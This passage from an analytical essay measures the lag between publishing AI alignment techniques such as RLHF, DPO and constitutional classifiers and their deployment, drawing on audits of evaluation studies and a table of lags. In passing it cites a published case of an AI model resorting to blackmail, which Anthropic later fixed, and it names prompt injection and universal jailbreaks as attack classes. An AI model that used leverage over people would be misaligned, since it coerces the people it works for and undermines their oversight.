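Academics also publish after they have done the work, which makes the measured lags of outside techniques too short as well. If a university team finishes its experiments in January, a journal publishes the paper in October and a company deploys the method the following March, the measured lag is five months, but the real lag is 14.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. It counted the days from the release of the newest model named in each study to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Thirty-five of the 40 studies included at least one model that already had a public successor, and only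 three had clearly rerun tests on a newer model.

Barring early access, the delay between test and publication can't be longer than the age of the newest model tested, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The delay can be much shorter if researchers pick an old model. Three preprints in the audit, all posted on the same day in July 2026, used models between 455 and 722 days old.

Iacono's sample is small, and he chose it for variety, so it can't represent the whole field. No second person checked his coding, and he produced the paper in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reaches a compatible result from a far larger sample of 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Among the 5,775 records that named a model the researchers could date, the average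 gap between the newest model's release and publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

The data suggest that the lag in medical studies came from the choice of older models rather than a slowdown in publishing. Randomised trials, the slowest kind of study, tested much older models than other studies did. But among studies that named a model family still in development, trials were no further behind than the rest. The difference arose because 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore attribute it to the choice of model and not the length of the research. Only 22 trials named a current family, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of slow research. The 18-month figure may also be too high, because a study that names only "ChatGPT" is counted as using the oldest model family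 of that name, even if its authors had access to a newer one.

Similarly, part of the gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured in their audit of applied research is unrelated to time, because researchers often tested a company's cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one, such as GPT-4o, was already available.

The figure for preprints is probably the relevant one for alignment techniques, since the RLHF and DPO papers first appeared as preprints. If DPO's experiments were two months old when the Stanford team posted the paper, its lag to Llama 3 was 13 months instead of 11. A similar correction would also lengthen RLHF's lag, so the comparison between the two would hardly change.

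### What is left without the deployment papers

Inoculation prompting doesn't show that the lag has shortened, because Anthropic was already using the method when both papers on it came out. Defenders of the shorter lag can point out that the papers appeared before Anthropic disclosed that it used the method, and that neither was a write-up of a finished product. But this shows only that the public and private versions of an idea can develop at about the same time.

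The lag can also be measured from a published failure to its fix, which took Anthropic four to six months for the blackmail problem. But a company can still choose the start date. If Anthropic had not disclosed the problem until the fix was ready, the interval would have been zero. Outsiders made prompt injection and universal jailbreaks public, so no company controlled when those intervals began. They lasted 22 months for prompt injection and 17 to 28 months for universal jailbreaks.

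The table below sorts the techniques by who wrote the paper and whether the method was already in a released model.

| Technique | Who published it | In a released model before the paper? | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | University researchers | No | 11 months |
| Constitutional AI | The company that deployed it | No | 3 months |
| Instruction hierarchy | The company that deployed it | No | 3 months |
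| Constitutional classifiers | The company that deployed it | No | 4 months |
| Inoculation prompting | Two teams, one mostly outside the companies | Yes | −5 months |
| Rule-based rewards | The company that deployed it | Yes | −16 months, or 0 from the GPT-4 report |
| Deliberative alignment | The company that deployed it | Yes | −3 months |
| Training on reasons for good conduct | The company that deployed it | Yes | −6 months |

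Excluding every method that was in a released model before its paper was published leaves lags of 3, 3, 4 and 11 months, compared with 65 months for RLHF. OpenAI also trained o1 on the instruction hierarchy, so that technique's lag is at most eight months even if GPT-4o mini doesn't count as a frontier model.

On a strict reading, the papers on Constitutional AI, the instruction hierarchy and constitutional classifiers are also deployment papers, since all three techniques reached customers within four months. Excluding them leaves only DPO, and the lag then falls from 65 months to 11. This fall of 54 months is 87% of the original 62-month fall. If the end point is instead the larger Llama 3 model of July 2024, the fall is 82% of the original. The reduction is large, but it rests on one technique, which was also easy to adopt.

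The evidence for shorter lags is weaker if each lag is counted from the earlier work the method built on. The instruction hierarchy, constitutional classifiers and deliberative alignment then have lags of 21 to 31 months, still less than half of RLHF's 65. Constitutional AI and DPO, dated from the June 2017 RLHF paper, have lags of 69 and 82 months. These had to be longer than RLHF's, because they run from the same paper to products released after ChatGPT.

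The negative lags were the only sign that adoption kept getting faster after Claude's release in March 2023, and without them the lags show no trend.
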